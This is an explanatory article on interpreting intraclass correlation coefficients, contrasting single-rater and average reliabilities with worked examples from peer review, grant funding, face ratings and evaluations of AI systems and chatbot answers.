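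A pilot has to be reasonably large to give a useful estimate of how many raters are needed. The six targets in the Shrout and Fleiss table give an ICC(2,1) of 0.29, with a lower confidence limit of 0.02. To get an average rating with a reliability of 0.75, a researcher would need eight raters based on the estimate, but well over a hundred based on the lower limit.

The number of raters needed also varies with the task. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people rate meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when items are shown out of context and 25 to 29 when they are shown in context. Those numbers imply single-rater reliabilities of about 0.39 and 0.25. Items in the study received between 8 and 20 ratings, so the estimate for items in context is an extrapolation.

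### A value of 0.2 for one rater or for a mean

An ICC of 0.2 describes very different ratings depending on whether it belongs to one rater or to a mean:

| Number of raters | Reliability of the mean if one rater's is 0.2 | Reliability of one rater if the mean's is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.015 |

A single-measures ICC of 0.2 means that one person's score is mostly noise, but an affordable panel can still produce a usable mean. Much lower values can be enough when many scores are averaged. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a simulated benchmark on which one graded answer has a reliability of about 0.09 as a measure of a model's ability. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 100 such answers has a reliability of about 0.91.

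An average-measures ICC of 0.2 is much worse than a single-rater ICC of 0.2, because it already includes the benefit of averaging. Its ratio of target variance to noise variance is 1 to 4. A reliability of 0.75 needs a ratio of 3 to 1, so the panel would have to be twelve times larger. A panel of three raters would have to grow to 36, and a panel of ten to 120.

A reader who sees "ICC = 0.2" without the form or the number of raters can't tell whether it describes a single rater or an average of several. The p-value won't help. Shrout and Fleiss note that the significance test for an average is the same as for a single rater, so both coefficients from a given set of ratings have the same p-value.

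### Cronbach's alpha

Many papers report the reliability of a mean as Cronbach's alpha, which equals ICC(3,k) when raters take the place of questionnaire items. Its formula is then

α = [k ÷ (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the raters' variances) ÷ (variance of the targets' total scores)]

If raters agree about which targets are better, their scores rise and fall together, so the targets' totals vary widely. If their scores are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the raters' variances, and alpha is 0. In the Shrout and Fleiss table, the raters' variances are 2.67, 2.70, 2.67 and 6.27, which add up to 14.3. The variance of the six totals is 45.0. Alpha is therefore (4 ÷ 3) × (1 − 14.3 ÷ 45.0), or 0.91, the same as ICC(3,4). A rater who adds two points to every score changes none of these variances, so alpha does not depend on how strict each rater is.

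Like any average-measures ICC, alpha rises with the number of raters, following the Spearman-Brown formula. Researchers who know alpha as a measure of "internal consistency" may not expect this, and may take a high value as evidence that the raters closely agree.

### Two panels with high and low coefficients

*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests CoDaS, an AI system that searches data from devices such as smartwatches for possible signs of disease. The paper reports both ICC(3,k) and Krippendorff's alpha for two panels. Krippendorff's alpha, unlike Cronbach's, measures the reliability of individual ratings and counts differences in raters' strictness as disagreement.

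In the first panel, fifteen experts assessed research papers written by CoDaS and other AI systems, without knowing which system had written each one. Kim and colleagues calculated reliability from 21 sessions in which a reviewer scored the same three systems on seven qualities. Overall, ICC(3,k) was 0.888 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443. In the second panel, twelve clinicians each rated 17 candidate biomarkers on seven five-point scales. ICC(3,12) ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 to 0.53.

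Kim and colleagues explain both gaps by saying that the raters used the scale differently but agreed about which systems or biomarkers were better. That would be reassuring, since differences in strictness don't affect a ranking. But the two coefficients also differ because one describes a mean and the other a single rating.

The second panel allows a direct test. Every clinician rated every biomarker, so k is 12. The inverse formula converts 0.87 and 0.95 to about 0.36 and 0.61 for one clinician. The paper's appendix gives the single-rater values, which match apart from rounding:

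| Quality rated | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC(3,1) | ICC(3,12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Influence on advice to patients | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Meaningful effect size | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Novelty | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Validity | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Added value | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Confidence to act | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

ICC(3,1) ignores differences in strictness but involves no averaging, so it can be used to separate the two effects in the gap between Krippendorff's alpha and ICC(3,12). On average, ICC(3,1) is 0.04 higher than alpha and 0.43 lower than ICC(3,12), so averaging accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap.

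The paper's explanation is therefore mostly wrong for this panel. Individual clinicians disagreed a good deal about how the biomarkers compared with one another, especially about whether they would act on them. Some of that could come from how they used the scale, because ICC(3,1) falls if one clinician uses all five points and another uses only the middle three. But constant differences in strictness account for only a small part of the disagreement.

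The first panel is harder to check because Kim and colleagues don't report k. The 21 sessions were split across three datasets, with nine, four and eight in each. If k was between four and nine, single-rater consistency was between 0.66 (k = 4) and 0.47 (k = 9), so averaging would again explain most of the gap. The 0.888 also depends on only three systems. CoDaS averaged 3.74 out of 5, far ahead of the other two at 2.12 and 1.63, so the coefficient mainly shows that reviewers could recognise a clear favourite.

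PainterBench has a similar gap. For creativity, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.25 and the average-measures consistency is 0.80. With twelve raters, an average-measures value of 0.80 corresponds to a single-rater value of 0.25, so averaging alone can explain the difference.

### Reporting the average

The reliability of the mean is the right value for an analysis that uses the mean. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the clinicians' mean validity ratings and the confidence levels that CoDaS had assigned to the biomarkers. These mean ratings have a reliability of 0.91. Quoting the single-rater value of 0.47 would make the evidence look much noisier than it is. Li and Ni require that, when a correlation is corrected, the reliability refer to the same number of measurements as the scores being correlated.

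The same reasoning applies when the average is the score that will be used. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), a study of automated news selection, uses the average of several experts' ratings as an article's final quality score and reports ICC(2,k). Shrout and Fleiss give the example of a hospital team that makes decisions together, so the team is the natural unit. They add that such cases are unusual, and that researchers more often average because single ratings are too unreliable.

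However, a high average-measures ICC is poor evidence that individual raters agree. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticise the habit of reporting only Cronbach's alpha in research on first impressions. They cite the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp's observation that with 80 raters, an average correlation of 0.10 between them produces an alpha of 0.90. *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* raises the same concern about judgements that could matter in court.

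Kramer and colleagues asked ten students to rate how much the faces in 200 photographs resembled the student's own parents, a question on which people had little reason to agree. The average correlation between raters was 0.08, but Cronbach's alpha was 0.48. With 80 similar students, alpha would be about 0.87. That would correctly indicate that another 80 students would produce similar means, but not that any face resembled everybody's parents or that one student's answers could predict another's.

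As a measure of the mean's reliability, alpha should rise with the number of raters even when agreement stays the same, because a mean of 80 ratings is more stable than a mean of ten. Kramer and colleagues consider this rise a flaw, but it is one only if alpha is supposed to measure agreement. It is a mistake to describe a high alpha as "high agreement".

A reliable mean can also conceal a sound and important objection. Eleven of the twelve clinicians in the CoDaS study rated the validity of a link between irregular sleep and depression as 4 or 5. The twelfth rated it 1 because the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep, so part of the link could come from the overlap in what was measured. The mean was 4.17, and the twelfth clinician's score counts statistically as noise.

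A paper that uses mean ratings should report ICC(3,k), ICC(3,1) and the number of raters, k. ICC(3,k) shows whether the means are reliable enough for the analysis, and ICC(3,1) shows how far to trust a single rater doing the same task.

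## What a value below 0.2 means

Researchers often describe an ICC with a word, and three common scales place 0.2 at or near the bottom. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti called values below 0.40 "poor". Koo and Li use the same word for anything below 0.50, and their "good" range starts at 0.75. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled values from 0 to 0.20 "slight". They devised their scale for Cohen's kappa, but researchers often use it for other coefficients.

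These boundaries are conventions. Landis and Koch described theirs as arbitrary, and Koo and Li acknowledge that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. The 0.50 boundary does have a natural meaning, because an ICC falls below it when noise contributes more variance than the targets do. But Liljequist and colleagues argue that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use.

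The same ratings can also get different labels, depending on whether the ICC is for a single review or the mean of several. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers about 89,000 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. At one of them, the Foundation Dam, the ICC for a single review, ICC(1,1), is 0.18, which is "poor" on Koo and Li's scale. Applications there received 4.6 reviews on average, and the ICC for the mean of those reviews, ICC(1,k), is 0.50, at the bottom of the "moderate" range.

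### Errors in a single score

If a single-measures ICC is 0.2, four-fifths of the variance in ratings comes from something other than the targets. The standard error of measurement turns this into a typical distance between a rating and the target's true score:

standard error = standard deviation of the ratings × √(1 − ICC)

At an ICC of 0.2, the typical error in a rating is 0.89 times the standard deviation of all the ratings, because the square root of 1 − 0.2 is 0.89. On average, two people who score the same target differ by 89 per cent as much as two people who score different targets.

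A high rating is weak evidence of a high true score. At an ICC of 0.2, if ratings are normally distributed, the best estimate of a target's true score is only a fifth as far from the mean as its rating. A rating two standard deviations above the mean implies a true score about 0.4 standard deviations above it. One rating reduces the uncertainty about a target's true score only from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.40.

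The error in points depends on how widely the scores spread. At the Foundation Dam, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.84 on a seven-point scale, which gives a standard error of about 0.76 points. The Kavli Trust, another of the four funders, has a higher ICC(1,1) of 0.26, but its scores have a standard deviation of 1.64 and a standard error of about 1.41 points. Its reviewers distinguish applications better despite the larger errors because the applications' scores vary more.

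### How often raters agree on the order

Suppose two raters each compare the same two targets, drawn at random. If the ratings are normally distributed, the probability that both raters put the targets in the same order is

½ + arcsin(ICC) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. Each rater's strictness cancels out when they compare two targets, so the formula needs the single-measures ICC for consistency. The difference that one rater sees between the targets then has a correlation with the difference that the other rater sees, and that correlation equals the ICC. The formula gives the probability that two normal variables with that correlation, each averaging zero, have the same sign.

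A similar formula, with √ICC in place of the ICC, gives the probability that one rater's order matches the order of the true scores. This probability is higher than the probability that two raters' orders match, because the true scores contain no noise.

| Single-measures ICC | Standard error, as a share of the spread of ratings | Two raters choose the same order | One rater matches the true order |
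|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 52% | 57% |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 56% | 65% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 80% | 85% |

Chance would give 50 per cent in the last two columns, so at 0.2 two raters agree on the order only slightly more often than chance. The figures apply to random pairs, many of which have similar true scores. But even if one target's true score is two true-score standard deviations above another's, a single rater will put the better one first only about 76 per cent of the time. The formula also does not allow for ties, and many pairs will tie on a real scale with few points.

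The same calculation applies to the mean ratings of panels. If an average-measures ICC is 0.2, two panels have a 56 per cent chance of agreeing on the order of two targets.

### Confidence intervals

An ICC from a sample of targets is only an estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the population value in 95 per cent of repeated studies. For ICC(3,1), the procedure starts from F, the mean square between targets divided by the residual mean square. The coefficient is a function of that ratio and the number of raters:

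ICC(3,1) = (F − 1) ÷ (F + k − 1)

Statisticians know how much F varies from sample to sample, so they can find limits for F and convert them into limits for the ICC. With few targets, the mean square between targets rests on few deviations, and one unusual target can change it greatly. These are the intervals for an estimated ICC(3,1) of 0.20 with three raters:

| Number of targets | 95% confidence interval |
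|---|---|
| 15 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| 30 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.13 to 0.27 |

Koo and Li advise readers to apply the labels to the confidence interval, not the estimate. With 15 targets, reliability could be anything from zero to moderate. The minimum they suggest, 30 varied targets and three raters, is just enough to show that reliability is poor, but not to rule out zero.

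Small samples can also bias the estimate. *How many athletes are enough?* simulated sports tests that each athlete takes twice. When the true ICC(2,1) was between 0.60 and 0.80, estimates from eight athletes were about 0.05 too low on average. With 100 athletes, the bias almost disappeared. The confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should at every sample size. The simulation did not cover true values near 0.2, but a bias of that size would be small compared with the interval widths in the table.

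### Negative estimates

Chance can easily produce a negative estimate when the true reliability is low but positive. With three raters, ten targets and a population ICC(3,1) of 0.2, about one study in five will produce a negative estimate. With 30 targets, about one in 20 will. If the population value is zero, slightly more than half of estimates will be negative.

A negative value is not evidence that raters systematically reverse one another's judgements, and it doesn't establish that reliability is exactly zero. The upper confidence limit shows the highest reliability consistent with the data. If even that limit is below zero, chance is a poor explanation for the negative value, and the researcher should look for a problem such as one rater having used the scale backwards.

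The lowest possible single-measures estimate is −1 ÷ (k − 1), which is −1 with two raters and −0.5 with three. Average-measures estimates have no lower limit. When the targets' averages are nearly equal, the formula for ICC(3,k) divides by a number close to zero, so a value such as −3 is not necessarily a calculation error.

Researchers sometimes replace negative estimates with zero. This is harmless when describing one study, but it biases an average across several studies upwards because it removes errors in only one direction.

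### Coefficients near 0.2 in peer review

Values around 0.2 are common when experts judge research. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, studied a service in which about 5,000 scientists and clinicians recommend published biomedical papers and rate them good (1), very good (2) or exceptional (3). For papers with two to six ratings, the ICC ranged from 0.15 to 0.21. Bornmann doesn't name the form of ICC, but the published counts for papers with two ratings give a single-rater ICC(1,1) of 0.21. The values also don't rise with the number of raters, whereas average-measures coefficients would.

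The 14,476 papers with two ratings show what such a value looks like in practice:

| Pair of ratings | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 51% | 43% |
| One "good", one "exceptional" | 5% | 9% |

Kappa for these papers is 0.14, which is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. The ICC for the same ratings is 0.21, which would count as "fair" on that scale. This is a good reason not to apply one coefficient's labels to another.

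The confidence interval for these papers is 0.20 to 0.23, so sampling error does not explain the low reliability. However, the estimate covers only papers that at least one expert had already thought worth recommending, which leaves out most weak ones. The raters could also see one another's recommendations, which Bornmann expected to make their ratings more similar, but agreement was still low.

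Higher ratings nevertheless tended to go to more highly cited papers. Of the "good" ratings, 41 per cent went to papers in the most cited tenth for their field and year, compared with 57 per cent of the "very good" ratings and 70 per cent of the "exceptional" ones. Part of this difference reflects the journals in which the papers appeared, since the shares were 48, 55 and 60 per cent after Bornmann adjusted for the journals' citation rates. Tens of thousands of ratings can still show a pattern when their reliability is 0.2, even though a single rating is a poor guide to one paper.

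Journal reviewers agree about as little when they judge only whether a study is sound. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to ignore novelty and importance. Reviewers recommended rejection, major revision, minor revision or acceptance. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.193. The ICC for the first two reviewers of each manuscript was 0.192, and weighted kappa was also 0.192.

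Teplitskiy and colleagues do not say which form of ICC they used, but it is almost certainly a single-measures coefficient. If 0.192 were the reliability of the mean of two reviewers, one reviewer's reliability would be only 0.11, well below the alpha and weighted kappa, which both describe individual ratings. True agreement was probably slightly higher than these values, because the researchers randomly changed 3 per cent of the decisions to protect confidentiality.

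The first-round decisions have been described as "perilously close to bearing no relationship with one another". That is a fair description of two reviews of one manuscript, but a coefficient of 0.19 from thousands of manuscripts is clearly different from zero.

Values at other journals are somewhat higher. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined results from 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.39. This mean pools 35 ICCs with nine ordinary correlations, but the ICCs alone give almost the same value. It comes from a model that allows true reliability to differ between studies. A model that assumes one common value, and so gives large studies more weight, gives a mean of 0.23. The mean Cohen's kappa, in the studies that reported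 it, was 0.17.

The two ICC means differ because larger studies tend to report lower reliability. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the expected ICC falls from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for a study of 500. They attribute this to publication bias, since small studies with low coefficients are less likely to be published. If they are right, the average for journal review is below 0.34, and the results from F1000Prime and *PLOS ONE* are less unusual than they seem.

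Grant reviewers' ratings have similar reliability. ICC(1,1) values range from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites earlier single-rater reliabilities of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 for the sciences and about 0.23 for medical research. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) put typical correlations between grant reviewers at 0.2 to 0.4 and treat this as a limit on how closely an automated scorer can match the reviewers.

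### The cost in funding decisions

A funder uses ratings to choose proposals, so it may care less about the reliability coefficient than about how often it funds the wrong ones. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, estimate that frequency from the reliability of one rater, the number of raters and the proportion of proposals selected.

They assume that the funder wants the proposals with the highest true scores but can see only the mean ratings. If it has money for 5 per cent of proposals, the right choices are the 5 per cent with the highest true scores. The false positive rate is the share of funded proposals that do not belong to this group. (In most other fields, the term means the share of undeserving candidates who are accepted, which would be far lower here.)

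Their most extreme example uses figures from reviews by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, where the lowest reported ICC(1,1) was 0.14, two raters scored each proposal and as few as 5 per cent were selected. The calculation has five steps:

1. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of two ratings: 2 × 0.14 ÷ (1 + 0.14), or 0.246.
2. The square root of that reliability, 0.496, is the correlation between the mean ratings and the true scores.
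3. If both are normally distributed, the top 5 per cent on each lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.
4. The joint distribution of two normal variables with a correlation of 0.496 puts about 1.2 per cent of proposals above both cut-offs. These are the proposals that the funder selects correctly.
5. Dividing 1.2 per cent by the 5 per cent selected gives 0.24, so the false positive rate is about 0.76. Bartoš and Martinková print 0.75.

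In a round of 260 proposals, the funder would support 13, and only about three of them would be among the 13 with the highest true scores. A lottery would select fewer than one of those top 13 on average, so the reviewers help, but most of the best proposals would go unfunded.

The result depends heavily on how selective the funder is. If it used the same ratings to select half of the proposals, the false positive rate would be about 0.33, compared with 0.50 for a lottery. At the US National Institutes of Health, one rater's reliability was 0.34, proposals had 2.79 raters on average and 18 per cent were selected. Bartoš and Martinková estimate a false positive rate of 0.40 there. They find that most of the differences between the funders they compare come from the proportion of proposals selected, not from reliability.

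A false positive rate also counts all mistakes equally, so funding the proposal ranked 14th instead of the one ranked 13th counts as much as funding one of the worst. The errors look less serious when measured by the average true score of the selected proposals. In the 5 per cent example, this would be about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean of all proposals, compared with 2.1 if the ratings were perfectly reliable. The funder gets about half of the possible improvement in average quality, although three-quarters of its choices count as errors.

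Bartoš and Martinková regard their estimates as lower bounds, because a true score is only an average opinion and may not measure what the funder wants.

In tests on simulated data, the method worked well when its assumptions held, but differences in raters' strictness made it underestimate false positives when few applicants were selected. This problem was worst with few raters and low reliability, as in the example with a rate of 0.75. The estimates are also averages over many possible rounds, and when a funder selects only 13 proposals, the number of mistakes in any one round can differ greatly from the average. Funders often consider more than the ratings, so the 0.75 describes what would happen if these ratings alone determined the decisions.

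## Why the coefficient can be low

Very different sets of ratings can produce the same low ICC. In each of these three invented studies, the raters use a ten-point scale and ICC(3,1) is 0.10:

| Study | V(target) | V(interaction) | V(error) | Typical gap between two raters | Correlation between a rater's first and second scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | 0.40 | 0 | 3.60 | 2.7 points | 0.10 |
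| Similar targets | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.8 points | 0.10 |
| Settled differences of taste | 0.40 | 3.20 | 0.40 | 2.7 points | 0.90 |

The typical gap is the square root of twice the noise variance, and it excludes differences in strictness between raters. The last column is the sum of V(target) and V(interaction), divided by the total. It includes V(interaction) because a rater's stable preferences affect the scores again when they rate the same targets a second time.

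The raters who scored similar targets have a tenth of the careless raters' error variance. The raters with settled tastes each score very consistently but disagree with one another. To tell the three cases apart, a researcher needs to know how large the disagreements are and whether each rater would give the same scores again.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) similarly argues that problems with different sources can look alike in the labels people produce for AI systems, yet need different changes to the labelling process. Drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews, it lists five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity.

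### Similar targets

Suppose the raters' error variance is 1. If the targets' variance is 4, the ICC is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the same raters then score targets whose variance is only 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2, although the raters are just as careful. This problem is called restricted range, and it occurs when the targets differ too little for the raters to tell them apart.

If the noise stays the same, the ICC for a new set of targets follows from the ICC for an old one:

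ICC(new) = 1 − [1 − ICC(old)] × V(old) ÷ V(new)

where V is the total variance of the ratings. A researcher who has ratings of a more varied set can use this formula to check whether restricted range accounts for a low value.

A single disagreement can bring a coefficient down to zero. In a test of *ragR* (2026), a tool for assessing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, two annotators judged whether 30 statements had support. One said yes to all 30 and the other said yes to 29. Kappa is 0, and ICC(3,1) would be 0 too, because the first annotator's scores don't vary and so cannot covary with the second's.

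Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, studied restricted range in grant review, using 72 proposals reviewed for the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) and 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Over the full range, ICC(1,1) was 0.37 for the AIBS and 0.34 for the NIH. They then ranked the proposals by average score and recalculated the coefficient for only the best or only the worst. It fell to about zero when they kept less than roughly the top 70 per cent or the bottom 45 per cent. In the AIBS data, leaving out the 17 worst-rated proposals lowered it from 0.37 to 0.04. Martinková, Netík and Hladká describe an interactive version of this demonstration in *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules*.

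In a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, mock panels reviewed 25 applications that the NIH had already funded. The estimated reliability was zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14, and other researchers cited this result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues reply that funders ask reviewers to score each proposal against all possible submissions. Reviewers who don't tell the best proposals apart under those instructions might still do so if asked.

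However, their method exaggerates the effect of restricted range, because they selected proposals using the same scores they used to calculate reliability. Removing proposals with low average scores removes some of the variation that error creates between proposals, but the ICC formula still subtracts the full amount. If scores are normally distributed, three reviewers score each proposal and ICC(1,1) is 0.34, the estimate would reach zero when a researcher kept the top 55 per cent. If new reviewers scored those same proposals, their ICC(1,1) would be about 0.25.

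The mock panels gave new scores, so this problem does not affect their result. Under the same assumptions, restricted range should lower ICC(1,1) for the top 18 per cent of NIH applications to about 0.21 if the NIH selected on the average of three scores, or to 0.10 if it selected perfectly. Restricted range alone can therefore explain much of the fall from 0.34, but not a fall to zero. Some applicants had also revised their proposals after an earlier review, which may have made the proposals more alike.

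Restricted range is a good defence of the reviewers, but it doesn't help a funder that uses their scores to choose among finalists, because the scores don't separate those proposals.

Erosheva and colleagues mention reporting the noise variance as an alternative, because it need not change when the targets become more alike. For the 55 best AIBS proposals it is 0.386, or a typical error of 0.62 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But the noise can change with the range. In both datasets reviewers disagreed most about proposals in the middle, so the conversion formula above is only approximate.

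### High agreement with an ICC near zero

In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists score 312 chatbot answers in English and Turkish on six qualities, from 1 to 5. Adjusted for differences in strictness, ICC(2,3) was 0.65 for comprehensiveness, but only 0.03 for accuracy and 0.01 for safety. Yet 88 per cent of the accuracy scores and 92 per cent of the safety scores were 4 or 5, and every pair of orthodontists gave safety scores within one point of each other on at least 98 per cent of answers.

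Two raters will usually be within a point of each other when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5. If each gave those scores 92 per cent of the time without looking at the answers, they would be within a point at least 85 per cent of the time. The orthodontists were within a point more often than that, but the high percentage makes their agreement look more impressive than it is.

Ozcan and Allaf attribute both near-zero values to restricted range rather than disagreement. That is plausible for safety but doubtful for accuracy. For two of the chatbots, the Turkish answers averaged 0.44 points lower for accuracy than the English ones. If all three orthodontists had scored the Turkish answers that much lower, this difference between targets would by itself have raised ICC(2,3) above 0.4. Since the coefficient was 0.03, most of the gap probably came from one orthodontist, which is a rater-by-target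 interaction that the high rate of near agreement does not show.

Only three safety scores were as low as 1, and all three came from one orthodontist, for answers that the other two scored 4 or 5. The set contained no answer that the whole panel considered unsafe, so the study can't show whether the orthodontists would agree about a dangerous one. Adding some deliberately unsafe answers would have tested this.

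The within-group agreement index, r_wg, measures how closely raters agree about one target. The psychologists Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed it in 1984:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the raters' scores for the target ÷ variance expected from random scores)

On a five-point scale, random scores have a variance of 2 if all five values are equally likely. If three raters give a target 4, 4 and 5, the variance of their scores is 0.33 and r_wg is 0.83. The index does not compare targets with one another, so it is not lowered by a restricted range, as the ICC is.

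The weakness of r_wg is that it depends on an assumption about how random scores would be distributed. If careless raters on this task would choose only between 4 and 5, the expected variance is 0.25, and the same three scores give an r_wg of −0.33. Even a high r_wg does not show that raters can recognise a bad target, because raters who give everything a 4 agree perfectly. r_wg is therefore a useful addition to an ICC but can't replace it.

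### Momentary error

Some raters give a different score when they see the same target again. To measure this with a retest, the researcher waits, then has raters rescore a random sample of the targets mixed with new ones. Half the variance of the differences between each rater's two scores estimates V(error). The delay needs to be long enough for raters to forget their first scores, but short enough that their standards haven't changed.

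*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a small retest. Annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The paper describes this as high stability, but with only 24 cases, the true rate for overall similarity could be anywhere from about 47 to 82 per cent. The rate of exact matches also depends on how many points of the scale people use, so it cannot be converted into a reliability coefficient.

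Self-consistency can differ greatly between raters. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed labels that four annotators gave to 500 pairs of sentences, each with a written explanation. Two months later the annotators judged the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The fitted model implies that a typical annotator rejected about 7 per cent of their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation more consistent would reject about 2 per cent, and one standard deviation less consistent about 21 per cent. Four people are too few to estimate that spread well, but self-consistency is still worth reporting for each rater separately, because one careless rater can lower the ICC for a whole panel.

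Language models used as judges also give inconsistent ratings across repeated runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times each with the same prompts. When the models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with articles, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks have no such figures for their human raters, so nobody can say whether people would have been more consistent.

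Turning off random sampling makes a model repeat its answer but doesn't make the answer better. In the summary task, all three models were slightly less accurate without sampling than in an average run with it. A majority vote over three runs was one to three percentage points more accurate than a single run.

Some changes between a rater's two scores are systematic. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the parts different labels. The labels followed nearly the same sequence, shifted by one step. This suggests that the expert's interpretation had changed in an orderly way, although the evidence comes from a single reader.

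The choice of targets can also distort a retest. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On the texts later used in a retest, the annotators' first scores had very low correlations with one another. When two annotators scored those texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.678, higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and first scores.

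If momentary error were the only source of disagreement, people should match their own earlier scores at least as well as they match somebody else's. But the retest texts were chosen because the annotators had originally disagreed about them by more than 50 points, and large disagreements often contain unusually large errors. Those errors lowered both the original agreement and the match between old and new scores. Agreement between annotators was therefore likely to improve somewhat on the retest even if they had become no more careful. A random sample of texts would have avoided this problem.

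### Settled differences of taste

Retests can also be used to measure the rater-by-target interaction. When variance from raters' strictness is excluded, the correlation between two different raters is the targets' share of the remaining variance. The correlation between one rater's two sets of scores is the combined share of the targets and the interaction. Subtracting the first correlation from the second gives the interaction's share.

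Beauty ratings provide three contrasting examples. Groups of about 40 people rated 50 faces, 50 computer-generated objects or 50 random patterns of coloured squares, and each person rated every image twice:

| Images | Same person, two ratings | Two different people | Shared taste | Private taste | Momentary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | about 30% | about 30% | about 40% |
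| Objects | 0.49 | 0.00 | about 0% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Random patterns | 0.07 | 0.00 | about 0% | under 10% | over 90% |

The ICC would be near zero for both the objects and the random patterns. People had real preferences among the objects but did not share them, and they had almost no stable preferences among the patterns. The second round immediately followed the first, so some people may have remembered their answers, which would inflate the estimate of private taste.

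Hönekopp proposed an index of private taste: V(interaction) ÷ [V(target) + V(interaction)], where V is variance and the interaction is between rater and target. For the beauty of faces, the index is about 0.5, so private and shared taste matter about equally.

The balance between shared and private variance depends on what people are asked to judge. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) finds that shared variance is larger for simple judgements such as masculinity, and private variance is larger for complex ones such as trustworthiness. In *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics* (2017), Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 700,000 ratings of faces by 7,000 people. The person judging had more influence on judgements of character, such as dominance, than on judgements of appearance. But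 this influence can include general leniency, such as a habit of finding everybody dominant, which is a rater effect and not an interaction between judge and face.

Private taste and restricted range can also combine to lower the coefficient. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that more diverse faces increase shared variance, so a high share of private taste may partly reflect faces that are too alike. It also reports that yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than ratings with several points.

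Without repeated ratings, a researcher can look for groups of like-minded raters. Momentary errors should be unrelated between raters, so raters who repeatedly depart from the average in the same direction on the same targets probably share a preference. Chew and colleagues propose a related test of whether particular pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's reasoning. Neither method can detect a preference that only one rater has.

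### Strictness and use of the scale

Constant differences in strictness between raters can explain a low ICC(2,k) but not a low ICC(3,k). In the orthodontic study's pilot, the three raters' average scores were 3.31, 3.79 and 4.17. In the main study, the mean ICC(2,3) over the six qualities was 0.23, and it rose to 0.38 after Ozcan and Allaf shifted the scores so that the raters had equal averages.

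Removing differences in strictness between raters raised the coefficient from 0.23 to 0.38. Once raters have equal averages, ICC(2,3) is almost the same as ICC(3,3), so 0.38 measures consistency. Other causes must explain why the coefficient rose no further.

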